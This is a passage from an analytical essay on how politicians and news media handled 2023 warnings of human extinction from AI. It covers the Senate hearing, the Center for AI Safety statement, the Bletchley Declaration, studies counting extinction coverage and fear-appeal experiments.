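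The phrase "quite wrong" let Altman avoid saying whether his product's successors might kill everyone. If he had said they might, the senators would have asked why he was building them, and if he had said they would not, he would have been disowning his own post under oath. Karine Jean-Pierre had faced a similar dilemma in March.

People who learned of the hearing second-hand mostly heard about jobs and other familiar harms. CNN (2023) quoted Altman's reply to Blumenthal as a forecast about employment. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in its *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023) that the senators were concerned about intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. But *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, posted on a forum for people who worry about existential risk, points out that Altman "doesn't correct the misunderstanding of the quote".

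### Twenty-two words

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, although he had previously avoided the word "extinction". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* reporter Roose (2023), for *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short because experts who shared a general worry disagreed about the particular risks and about what to do. He said that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message".

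The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped a short statement would make this easier. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private.

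The new sentence's brevity also made it easy to endorse. It gave no date, mechanism or remedy, so an official could agree with it without changing government policy. Anyone who endorsed Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, by contrast, had to explain the airstrikes, and anyone who endorsed the pause letter had to defend a six-month halt.

Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), none of Meta's leaders had signed, but a former president of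 Estonia and professors at Chinese universities had. The Center's staff checked each name by email or through personal contact, which was necessary because the pause letter's organisers had had to deal with pranksters.

The press release made a stronger claim than the sentence it announced. Its headline put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the dangers, but the signatories had compared only their priority. A government may give two dangers equal priority because one is more likely and the other more neglected. The staff also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures show only what the signatories think.

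### The front pages and the first official replies

The news organisations that reported the statement did not treat it as a joke. Roose's headline and DW's both put "risk of extinction" in quotation marks, which let editors print the phrase without vouching for it. O'Brien, of the Associated Press, reported a warning about "the perils that artificial intelligence poses to humankind". The Los Angeles Times went on to ask, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

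*The Times* of London carried the story on its front page the next morning, with an objection from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. According to a summary by Tomorrow's Papers, a website that collects front pages, she said that AI could "create huge destruction short of existential risk" and that talk of extinction distracted from problems that some chief executives did not want to face. Roose was also sceptical in places, noting that researchers sometimes do not explain how the disaster would happen. But he ended his article with Altman's "quite wrong" remark from the Senate hearing. Although Altman had named no danger when he made the remark, putting it at the end of a story about extinction made it sound as though he had meant extinction.

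Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts that reporters would wait for officials to take the claim seriously before doing so themselves. These reporters instead followed company heads and prize-winning scientists. This fits the earlier doubt about applying the hypothesis to AI, where companies hold most of the information.

The White House barely changed its language. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that "in order to seize the opportunities it presents, we must first mitigate its risks". The White House had published the same words nearly four weeks before the warning, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a fact sheet from 4 May that is mostly about rights, bias and product safety.

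On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby recalled a recent meeting with technology executives, said that AI held both promise and peril, and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." The transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at Kirby's opening banter but none during this exchange. In March the room had been laughing when Jean-Pierre said "very seriously."

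The statement may not explain the change of tone, because the reporter also asked an easier question than Peter Doocy's "It sounds crazy. But is it?" A security official who is asked whether he takes a threat seriously would be foolish to say no, whether or not he thinks the threat is real. Kirby and Jean-Pierre both deferred.

In London, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

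### How "two years" became a deadline

A few days later, on 5 June, one of Sunak's advisers, Matt Clifford, gave an interview to the television channel TalkTV, and a careful answer he gave was soon reported as a countdown. Clifford, a technology investor, chaired the government's new agency for high-risk research and was helping to set up its AI taskforce. (He now leads international affairs at Anthropic.) *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a Press Association report in The Irish Times, has the longest quotations from the interview.

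Clifford said people could already use AI to devise "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyberattacks. He distinguished these near-term risks from the long-term, existential risk in the statement, which concerned what would happen "once we effectively create a new species" more intelligent than humans. He conceded that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" of predictions for when computers would surpass people.

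The interviewer then asked Clifford what chance he gave that AI could wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he said. He immediately returned to weapons and said that, given where models should be in two years, there could be threats that would "kill many humans – not all humans".

He therefore gave "two years" as an early date for the arrival of superhuman AI, and he also applied it to a weapon that might kill many people. He gave no date for human extinction.

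| What Clifford said | What readers saw | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted weapons could kill many humans, "not all humans", given the models expected in two years | "AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation" (The National) | AI systems took the place of the people who would use the weapons, and "not all" disappeared |
| Two years is the "bullish end" of predictions for superhuman AI | "AI could outwit humans in two years" (RNA News) | One end of a range became the adviser's warning |
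| "The thing to focus on now" is learning how to control the models | Society "may have just two years to save the world" (Verdict) | An urgent task acquired a deadline |
| The chance of extinction is "not zero" | A "zero" percentage chance (Verdict) | The meaning reversed |

The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) has the least unfair of these headlines, because it keeps the word "many". The headline of RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*, a repost of another outlet's story, is harder to defend, because Clifford had offered two years as an extreme. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* told readers that they might have two years to save the world from a danger, but also said that this danger had no chance of wiping out humanity.

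The phrase "two years to save the world" combined Clifford's undated answer about extinction with a timeframe he had given for something else. He made the two easy to confuse by mentioning them together. The Press Association made it even easier by opening its report with "kill many humans" and leaving "not all humans" until much further down. This could have happened without anyone intending to mislead. Each change made the story shorter and more alarming, and readers who saw only a headline could not have noticed the changes.

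Clifford objected to the headlines on Twitter, writing that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". The engineering institution IET reported in *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* that he said the headlines did not reflect his views. Verdict described the same protest as reaffirming the interview. Both accounts can be true, since he stood by what he had said but objected to how editors had presented it.

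CERN's officials had said "zero" to avoid headlines like these. Clifford gave the more honest answer and got the headlines.

### From the Senate to Strasbourg

Sunak flew to Washington within hours of the interview to argue for international cooperation on AI, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In July, Blumenthal opened a second hearing. All three witnesses, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed the statement. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, quotes him as saying that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but "here and now". He had clearly become more urgent, but it is less clear that he had come to fear extinction, since "here and now" better describes present harms.

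Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further on 13 September in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. After listing what AI could do for health care, productivity and the climate, she warned against underestimating "the very real threats". She said that hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts had recently issued a warning, and read out their one-sentence statement in full. She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and said that Europe should lead the way on a global framework.

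She endorsed the warning as a reason to act but attributed the word "extinction" to the people who wrote it. The Commission's staff were less careful on X, where they posted the first half of the sentence without quotation marks, as the Commission's own opinion, and added that Europe should lead.

### Sunak and Harris

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before his summit. His government had just published papers on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. In one, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that people failed to control, although many experts thought such a threat very unlikely.

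He began with the risks of weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse, then said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He too read out the sentence from May. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act when the technology's biggest developers were themselves warning of them.

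Sunak both endorsed the warning and reassured the public, which is consistent because people can prepare for a risk without being alarmed by it. The phrase "right now" limits the reassurance to the present and leaves a later prime minister free to withdraw it. Unlike Jean-Pierre in March, Sunak could also point to published work by his own officials that supported both the warning and the reassurance. But he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and he announced an institute to test new models. Someone who accepted the extinction claim in full would hardly have found that remedy sufficient.

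Vice President Kamala Harris gave her speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened. She described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions". She said that people called these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity, and that they were profound and demanded global action. She then applied the word to harms to individuals. When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

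Harris spent two sentences agreeing with the extinction claim. But her examples of existential threats were weapons used by people, and she never mentioned a system that escapes human control, which is central to the extinction argument. She also widened "existential" to cover a cancelled insurance policy. This is fair as a moral point, because a ruined life matters fully to the person who lives it, but it drops Nick Bostrom's restriction of the word to harms that befall humanity as a whole. Her speech mainly redefined the word, and it argued for the change better than Blumenthal did because she knew the meaning she was replacing.

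### The Bletchley Declaration

On the same day, the British government published a declaration that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed for the summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. The signatories, including the United States and China, wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what their makers want. They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

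The text uses neither "extinction" nor "existential". "Catastrophic" could cover the death of everyone or a bad pandemic, so a government could sign without deciding which it meant. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had gone to Beijing beforehand, and his account doesn't suggest that China was responsible for the softer wording. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he described the talks as "pushing on an open door" and said that the Chinese wanted to discuss very similar kinds of risk.

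| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Blumenthal | Redefinition (jobs) |
| After 30 May | Jean-Pierre | Deferral, in a stock line |
| 31 May | Kirby | Deferral |
| 5 June | Clifford | Endorsement ("not zero") |
| 13 September | Von der Leyen | Endorsement, by quotation |
| 26 October | Sunak | Endorsement, by quotation, with reassurance |
| 1 November | Harris | Brief endorsement, then redefinition |
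| 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsement of a weaker claim ("catastrophic harm") |

### Why some officials repeated the claim

The list of signatories probably made the claim easier for politicians to repeat. A politician who quoted Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies could refer critics to them, instead of risking ridicule by saying on her own authority that AI might kill everyone. Both leaders who used the word "extinction" quoted the whole sentence and described the people behind it. Sunak came close to confirming this explanation when he gave the developers' own warnings as his reason for acting.

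Downing Street was already referring to "existential threats" before the statement gave it a list of eminent signatories to cite. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The three visitors were about to become the statement's best-known corporate signatories, so eminent people may well have influenced Sunak, but in person rather than through the statement.

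Famous signatories were not enough by themselves to make officials repeat the warning. The pause letter in March also had them, including Bengio and Russell, and the White House responded by talking about a process. Unlike the letter, the May statement was signed by the heads of the companies and asked for nothing specific. Because both differences were in the same document, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the lack of a specific request must have helped, because von der Leyen used the statement to argue for a worldwide framework of rules and Sunak used it in a speech against regulating too soon.

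Summit diplomacy explains the timing of Sunak's warning well. As host, he needed a danger that no country could handle alone, and loss of control over AI was one. Diplomacy is a poor explanation for von der Leyen's warning, since she was not the host and spoke seven weeks before the summit.

Both seem to have wanted to lead on regulation. Von der Leyen said so outright, while the EU's AI Act was in its final negotiations. After the summit, Clifford wrote in *What does the future of AI look like?*, a page on a British government website, that Britain "was the right country to host the summit" and was "laying down a serious marker". But officials could seek to lead without mentioning extinction. The Biden administration wanted to lead as well. Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October, and Harris told her London audience that American measures should be a model for other countries.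 The Associated Press' *White House news holds briefing after Biden signs executive order on A.I* (2023) summarised the dangers that the order addressed as false images, deeper inequality, and tools for scammers and criminals.

The three explanations are compatible. Ambition gave these leaders a reason to speak about AI, and the summit gave Sunak an occasion. Because others had signed the statement, he and von der Leyen could quote it without having to defend it alone. Harris could also have quoted it and named its signatories, but she chose to talk about health insurance.

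## How much of the coverage was about extinction

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish newspapers, found rather little coverage of long-term AI risks and fears of human extinction, although it opens by stating that these had received much media attention since the pause letter. By the autumn of 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak read the extinction statement aloud, many people believed that doom dominated the news about AI. In June of that year, the journal *Nature* had run an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

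Other researchers have counted AI coverage since 2022, mostly for other purposes. They usually include extinction in a wider category, such as "danger" or "safety failures", and people who quote the figures often forget this.

### The largest count

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 168 news sites in 27 countries. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that reported some effect of AI, summarize each harm or risk in them, and assign each summary to a category. They found 16,312 articles with at least one harm or risk, and about three per article.

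Existential risk came up in 7.24 percent of those 16,312 articles. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, came up in 50.6 percent. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, came up in 32.9 percent. Environmental damage was the least common of the six reported categories, at 1.86 percent.

Existential risk's share of the coverage was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, and it was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent). In Oceania the share among right-leaning outlets was 23.1 percent, but the sample had very few articles from those outlets. Allaham and colleagues concluded that existential risks were "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting.

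Even 7.24 percent is probably too high for extinction alone, because the category also includes wars that follow a loss of control over AI, and systems that work against human interests without killing everyone. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links, so the sample probably has few articles from subscription newspapers.

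The language model also made mistakes, and a simple formula shows how much they could matter. Precision is the fraction of the summaries filed under "existential" that belong there. Recall is the fraction of the truly existential summaries that the model caught. Then

true share ≈ measured share × precision / recall.

Two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries by hand to check the model. They kept only categories in which the model's recall was at least 0.7, and they accepted precision between 0.6 and 0.7 for some of them. If precision for existential risk was 0.65 and recall was 0.9, the true share would be about 5 percent. If precision was 0.9 and recall was 0.7, it would be about 9 percent. These are rough bounds because the formula fits summaries better than whole articles. Under any plausible correction, the share for existential risk remains far below the share for economic and political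 harms.

### A share of what?

Of the 16,312 articles, 7.24 percent is about 1,181 articles. The percentage would be different if those articles were compared with a different total.

| Denominator in the 27-country study | Articles | Existential share |
|---|---|---|
| All articles about AI in the sample | 42,853 | 2.8% |
| Articles that report any effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| Articles that report a harm or risk | 16,312 | 7.2% |

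The top row gives the chance that a random piece of AI news mentioned extinction or something like it, and the last row gives that chance for journalism about AI's dangers. Critics could therefore correctly cite the top row to argue that the press neglects the subject, or the last row to argue that the press is obsessed with it.

The Swedish figures vary even more. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion and debate pages of leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. Three academics divided up the 74 pieces and gave each a single code. They coded 11 as arguing about long-term risk, 31 as arguing about short-term risk and 32 as making no core argument about risk. Long-term risk was the subject of 26 percent of the pieces about risk, 15 percent of the pieces about AI and 3.5 percent of the pieces that mentioned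 AI. The last figure assumes that none of the 244 discarded pieces argued about long-term risk. "Long-term" included hypothetical scenarios short of extinction. Only one academic read each piece, so we don't know how often the coders would have disagreed.

The results also depend on whether an article can count under more than one risk. Allaham and colleagues counted each article under every risk it mentioned, which is why their six percentages add up to 115. Suppose they had counted each article only under its main risk, and that extinction was the main risk in half of the 1,181 articles that mentioned it and a passing remark in the rest. The existential share would fall to 3.6 percent of the articles about risk and 1.4 percent of all the articles about AI.

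The count also depends on whether coders read headlines or full texts. If a scientist warns of human extinction in the fourteenth paragraph of an article headed "AI could take a quarter of jobs", someone who codes headlines will file it under jobs, while someone who codes full texts and allows several codes will count it under both. Coding headlines can also overcount extinction, as when an editor puts "end of humanity" above a long interview that is mostly about something else. Full texts are a better record of what journalists wrote, but headlines are a better guide to what most people saw. The headline on Matt Clifford's remarks, for example, left out his qualification "not all humans".

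### When the category is too wide

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles about harms from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published over the same 34 months. This time they used GPT-4o to sort the harms into the seven domains of a risk classification from MIT. One domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones, figures that are easy to misquote.

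That domain includes extinction, but it also includes a complaint that ChatGPT's guardrails are crude and easily broken, so the 20 percent is not the share for extinction alone. It is about three times the 6.7 percent that the same team had found for existential risk in North America. The count by MIT domain is more reliable than the earlier count, but less useful for measuring coverage of extinction. The model's average agreement with the human coders was 0.90 on the MIT domains and 0.60 on the earlier categories, where 1 is perfect agreement.

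A broad category can also hide political differences. Within the safety domain in the American articles, left-leaning outlets wrote mainly about what chatbots did badly, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that might annihilate humankind or escape human control. This is consistent with the 27-country study, where the existential share was also higher for right-leaning outlets. But the most common category for those outlets was misuse of AI, which appeared in 43.1 percent of their articles on harms. Allaham and colleagues quote complaints in this category that the government was using AI to push left-wing politics.

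### Danger in the headlines

*'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) provides the best support for the belief that the press was preoccupied with doom. Roe and Perkins read 671 headlines about AI published in British newspapers between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and assigned each a single theme. "Impending danger" was the most common, with 248 headlines (37 percent), followed by explanations of what AI is or does (26 percent). Only 13 percent of the headlines were about AI's benefits. They found no clear difference between left-wing and right-wing papers.

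The paper gives three headlines as examples of "impending danger". One, from the *Daily Mail*, was about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another, from *The Independent*, was about a chatbot that Elon Musk planned to launch after warning of "annihilation". The third, from the *Telegraph*, was about a "chatbot boss" admitting that AI threatens "significant harm". This was Sam Altman at the Senate hearing in May, where he declined to name the harm. Only the Musk headline contains an extinction claim, and its subject is a product. The 37 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of headlines about extinction, and the real share may be far lower.

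In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure what they call AI anxiety. They collected 1,682 headlines published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after, from five national and five regional newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether the verb was one normally used for people, and whether the headline referred to the future. They combined these features statistically into one index.

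The index rose by 10.59 percent after the launch, with a fall of 6.82 percent in the national papers and a rise of 61.41 percent in the regional ones. The regional increase is probably exaggerated. Four of the five regional papers had smaller increases, and *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines, supplied a smaller share of the regional total after the launch than before, which alone would have raised the average.

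The index does not measure whether headlines were about extinction. A headline could score higher because it contained a pronoun or a question. Sanguinetti and Palomo asked GPT-4o whether each headline presented AI as something that could rise up and escape human control, but they combined the answer with three others, on dehumanization, obsolescence, and uses of AI for harms such as discrimination and disinformation. They also found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, although the negative share grew.

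Both pairs of researchers had a view on extinction before they counted. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that AI "might destroy our civilisation" as an example of a mistaken idea of what AI is. Roe and Perkins write that imminent destruction of the world does not seem an accurate assessment of the risk. They may be right, but researchers who treat extinction claims as distortions from the outset cannot use the number of those claims as independent evidence that the coverage was distorted.

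### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied the vocabulary of danger in the full text of 5,846 articles. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Software labelled the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In linguistics, a semantic frame is the kind of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it, and is largely unrelated to the framing of a news story. The word "warning", for instance, brings to mind a situation with a speaker and a topic.

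The researchers picked 19 semantic frames related to danger. These made up 1.76 percent of all frames before the launch and 2.19 percent after it, a relative increase of about 24 percent. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the new tone as more cautious and even alarmist.

Their counts for individual frames show what kind of alarm it was.

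| Semantic frame | Per 10,000 frames, before | Per 10,000 frames, after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | Yes |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 | Yes |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | No |
| Destroying | 5.1 | 5.7 | No |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | No |

Warnings tripled as a share of the language, while words for killing, destruction and catastrophe changed by no more than chance could explain. This is some evidence against a surge of extinction talk, but the software might label the phrase "risk of extinction" as a risk and not as a killing. The researchers therefore read 400 of the danger sentences. Much of the growth came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences about unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the total by one coder's count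 and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Some of these may have been implicit claims about extinction.

About 1.9 percent of the articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, both before and after the launch. The argument that AI could cause human extinction usually assumes this hypothetical system, which could do most of what people can.

However, those equal shares represent 15 articles before and 100 after, because the sites published more than six times as much about AI. The number of danger frames rose more than ninefold, from 861 to 8,146. Ryazanov and colleagues point out, in discussing another trend, that someone who reads only AI news may see a theme no more often than before, while someone who reads the news in general sees it far more often. A person who remembers many more stories about AI doom in 2023 than in 2022 is therefore probably remembering correctly, but it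 would be a mistake to infer that those stories displaced other stories about AI.

### The months nobody counted

Three of the studies end too early to be more than weak evidence for or against the belief that coverage was doom-laden. Roe and Perkins's sample ends on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The samples used by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Sanguinetti and Palomo end on 31 May. All three miss nearly everything newspapers printed about the statement, as well as the "two years" headlines in June and the run-up to the Bletchley summit in November. The 27-country study covers those months, but it averages over 34 months, so extinction could still have dominated coverage for a week or two.

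The counts of extinction coverage end in October 2024, and nobody seems to have published one for 2026. Claims about whether the share has grown since then are based on impressions.

### Too much or too little

Journalists and media scholars disagree about how the press should treat extinction claims, and measuring the share of coverage about extinction will not settle that disagreement. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues that AI coverage follows industry sources and adds to the hype. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the possibility of extinction deserves sustained reporting.

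Some counts support Nielsen. Ryazanov and colleagues report that a 2018 study of British coverage, which Nielsen co-wrote, raised the concern that industry's perspective dominated while activists, academics and the public got less attention. A follow-up on Britain and the United States found that ten AI scholars received 70 percent of the media space given to such experts. After ChatGPT's launch, words for leaders and their offices rose by about 70 percent as a share of the language around AI. Ryazanov and his co-authors think industry's dominance probably grew, although their software did not distinguish chief executives from presidents.

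Extinction claims only partly fit this criticism. An executive who warns that his product's successors could end the world also implies that the product is powerful, and a reporter who prints the warning without questioning it may help sell the product. But the heads of three leading companies signed the statement in May 2023, and if journalists had just repeated what the industry told them, one might expect more than 7 percent of the articles about risk to mention extinction. A defender of Nielsen's view could reply that companies rarely sign extinction statements, whereas they announce new products every week.

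Academics wrote eight of the eleven Swedish opinion pieces about long-term risk, academics and people from companies wrote two together, and industry authors wrote one. No one from politics or a non-governmental organization wrote any. Computer scientists also wrote none, though they contributed more of the 74 pieces overall than any other academic discipline. The academic authors came from fields such as mathematics, philosophy and economics, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the pieces. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a few persistent academics can keep the subject on opinion pages without help from companies or political parties. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose title translates as "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems", and left the coding of both to her colleagues.

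The best argument for Mecklin's position is that a story's importance depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. Newspapers report on nuclear weapons, for example, even in years when nobody fires one. One objection is that nuclear correspondents have treaties, tests and accidents to investigate, whereas reporters covering extinction by AI have often had little to report except the opinions of famous people. Reporters who must write regularly about a danger that has produced no events may end up quoting the same few people repeatedly.

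An article can mention extinction without doing the reporting that Mecklin wants. The *Independent* headline about Musk's chatbot mentions annihilation, but its news is a product launch. Nielsen could cite it as coverage that follows the industry, and Mecklin could cite it as a grave claim printed in passing. The published counts do not measure sustained reporting, which would require counting the articles in which a journalist examined the argument, asked critics about its steps, or checked what the companies were doing about it.

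João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen take a third position. In *Digital Journalism*, they examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, including the months after the statement. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they looked more at how the papers told the story of AI than at how often any one risk appeared. They found a recurring assumption that AI would inevitably transform society, although nobody knew how. They did not find systematic hype, though comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three papers.

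Magalhães still criticizes the journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he argues served the interests of the big technology companies. He also argues that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to AI. He does not say that the newspapers printed too much about existential fears.

An extinction claim can support that assumption of inevitability or contradict it. An executive who says AI might kill everyone but keeps building it leaves readers with the impression that nobody can stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much more frightening claim, but he wanted governments to shut the work down, which assumes that they can. Two newspapers could therefore give extinction the same amount of space and leave their readers with opposite ideas of what anyone could do about it. All the counts above would put both kinds of warning in the same category.

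## What experiments show about the effect on the public

A warning's effect on people depends partly on whether they think anyone can do something about the danger. Psychologists have studied this for decades using *fear appeals*, messages that try to move people by describing a threat, with or without a way to avert it. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and headlines about human extinction are both fear appeals.

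In 1992, the American communication researcher Kim Witte published the *extended parallel process model*, an influential account of how fear appeals work. In her model, people who meet a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. Otherwise, they judge whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for instance by booking a medical test, but if they doubt either, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or making fun of it.

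Extinction claims do badly on the second judgement, which is whether people can do anything about the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remedy was a worldwide shutdown backed by airstrikes, and the May 2023 statement did not include a remedy. Anybody can write to a legislator, but few people have reason to think their letter would stop a company in San Francisco or Beijing. If Witte is right, extinction claims are likely to frighten many people without making them act, and some people are likely to laugh. The laughter in the White House briefing room fits this prediction, although Peter Doocy's joke explains it just as well.

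*Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they assured people that a recommended action would help, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting habit. But they also worked without the assurance, and the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired. These results are more encouraging for people who issue warnings than Witte's model is. However, much of this research concerns health, where people can protect themselves by following the advice, whereas nobody can protect themselves individually from extinction.

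### Fifty people per article

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, ran some of the earliest surveys on AI. In April 2023 its researchers recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants. They gave each group of 50 one real media item to read or watch. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

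| Media item | People for whom AI entered or rose in the list | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
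| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Every item raised every measure, and Yudkowsky's essay, which discusses airstrikes, raised the estimated chance of extinction most. However, the researchers describe no comparison group and no other safeguard against people answering as they thought they should. Someone who lists causes of extinction, watches a video about AI and then lists causes again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Even someone who found the video absurd would be thinking about AI. If another group had watched something about volcanoes and answered the same questions twice, the researchers could have subtracted that effect.

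The staff inferred that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80 percent of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME*, against 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. The evidence does not establish this, because with 50 people in each group, the 18-point gap between CNN and Fox News on the first measure has a margin of error of about 19 points. Each outlet also presented a different speaker and argument, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of trust from the effect of content. The organisation deserves credit for publishing results unflattering to its founder, Barten, who co-wrote the *TIME* essay that tied for last on the second measure.

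The more trustworthy finding comes from the first list, which participants wrote before they had seen anything. The share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 percent in a similar round of surveys in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. That is an increase of 78 percent, not 178 percent as the Observatory reported. The news had covered ChatGPT heavily in the meantime, and at least 80 percent of the April participants had heard of it, so the increase may be a small case of agenda-setting.

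### The distraction hypothesis

Many critics of extinction claims worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. This claim is called the *distraction hypothesis*. *Nature*'s editors agreed with it in their 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though a committee there also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

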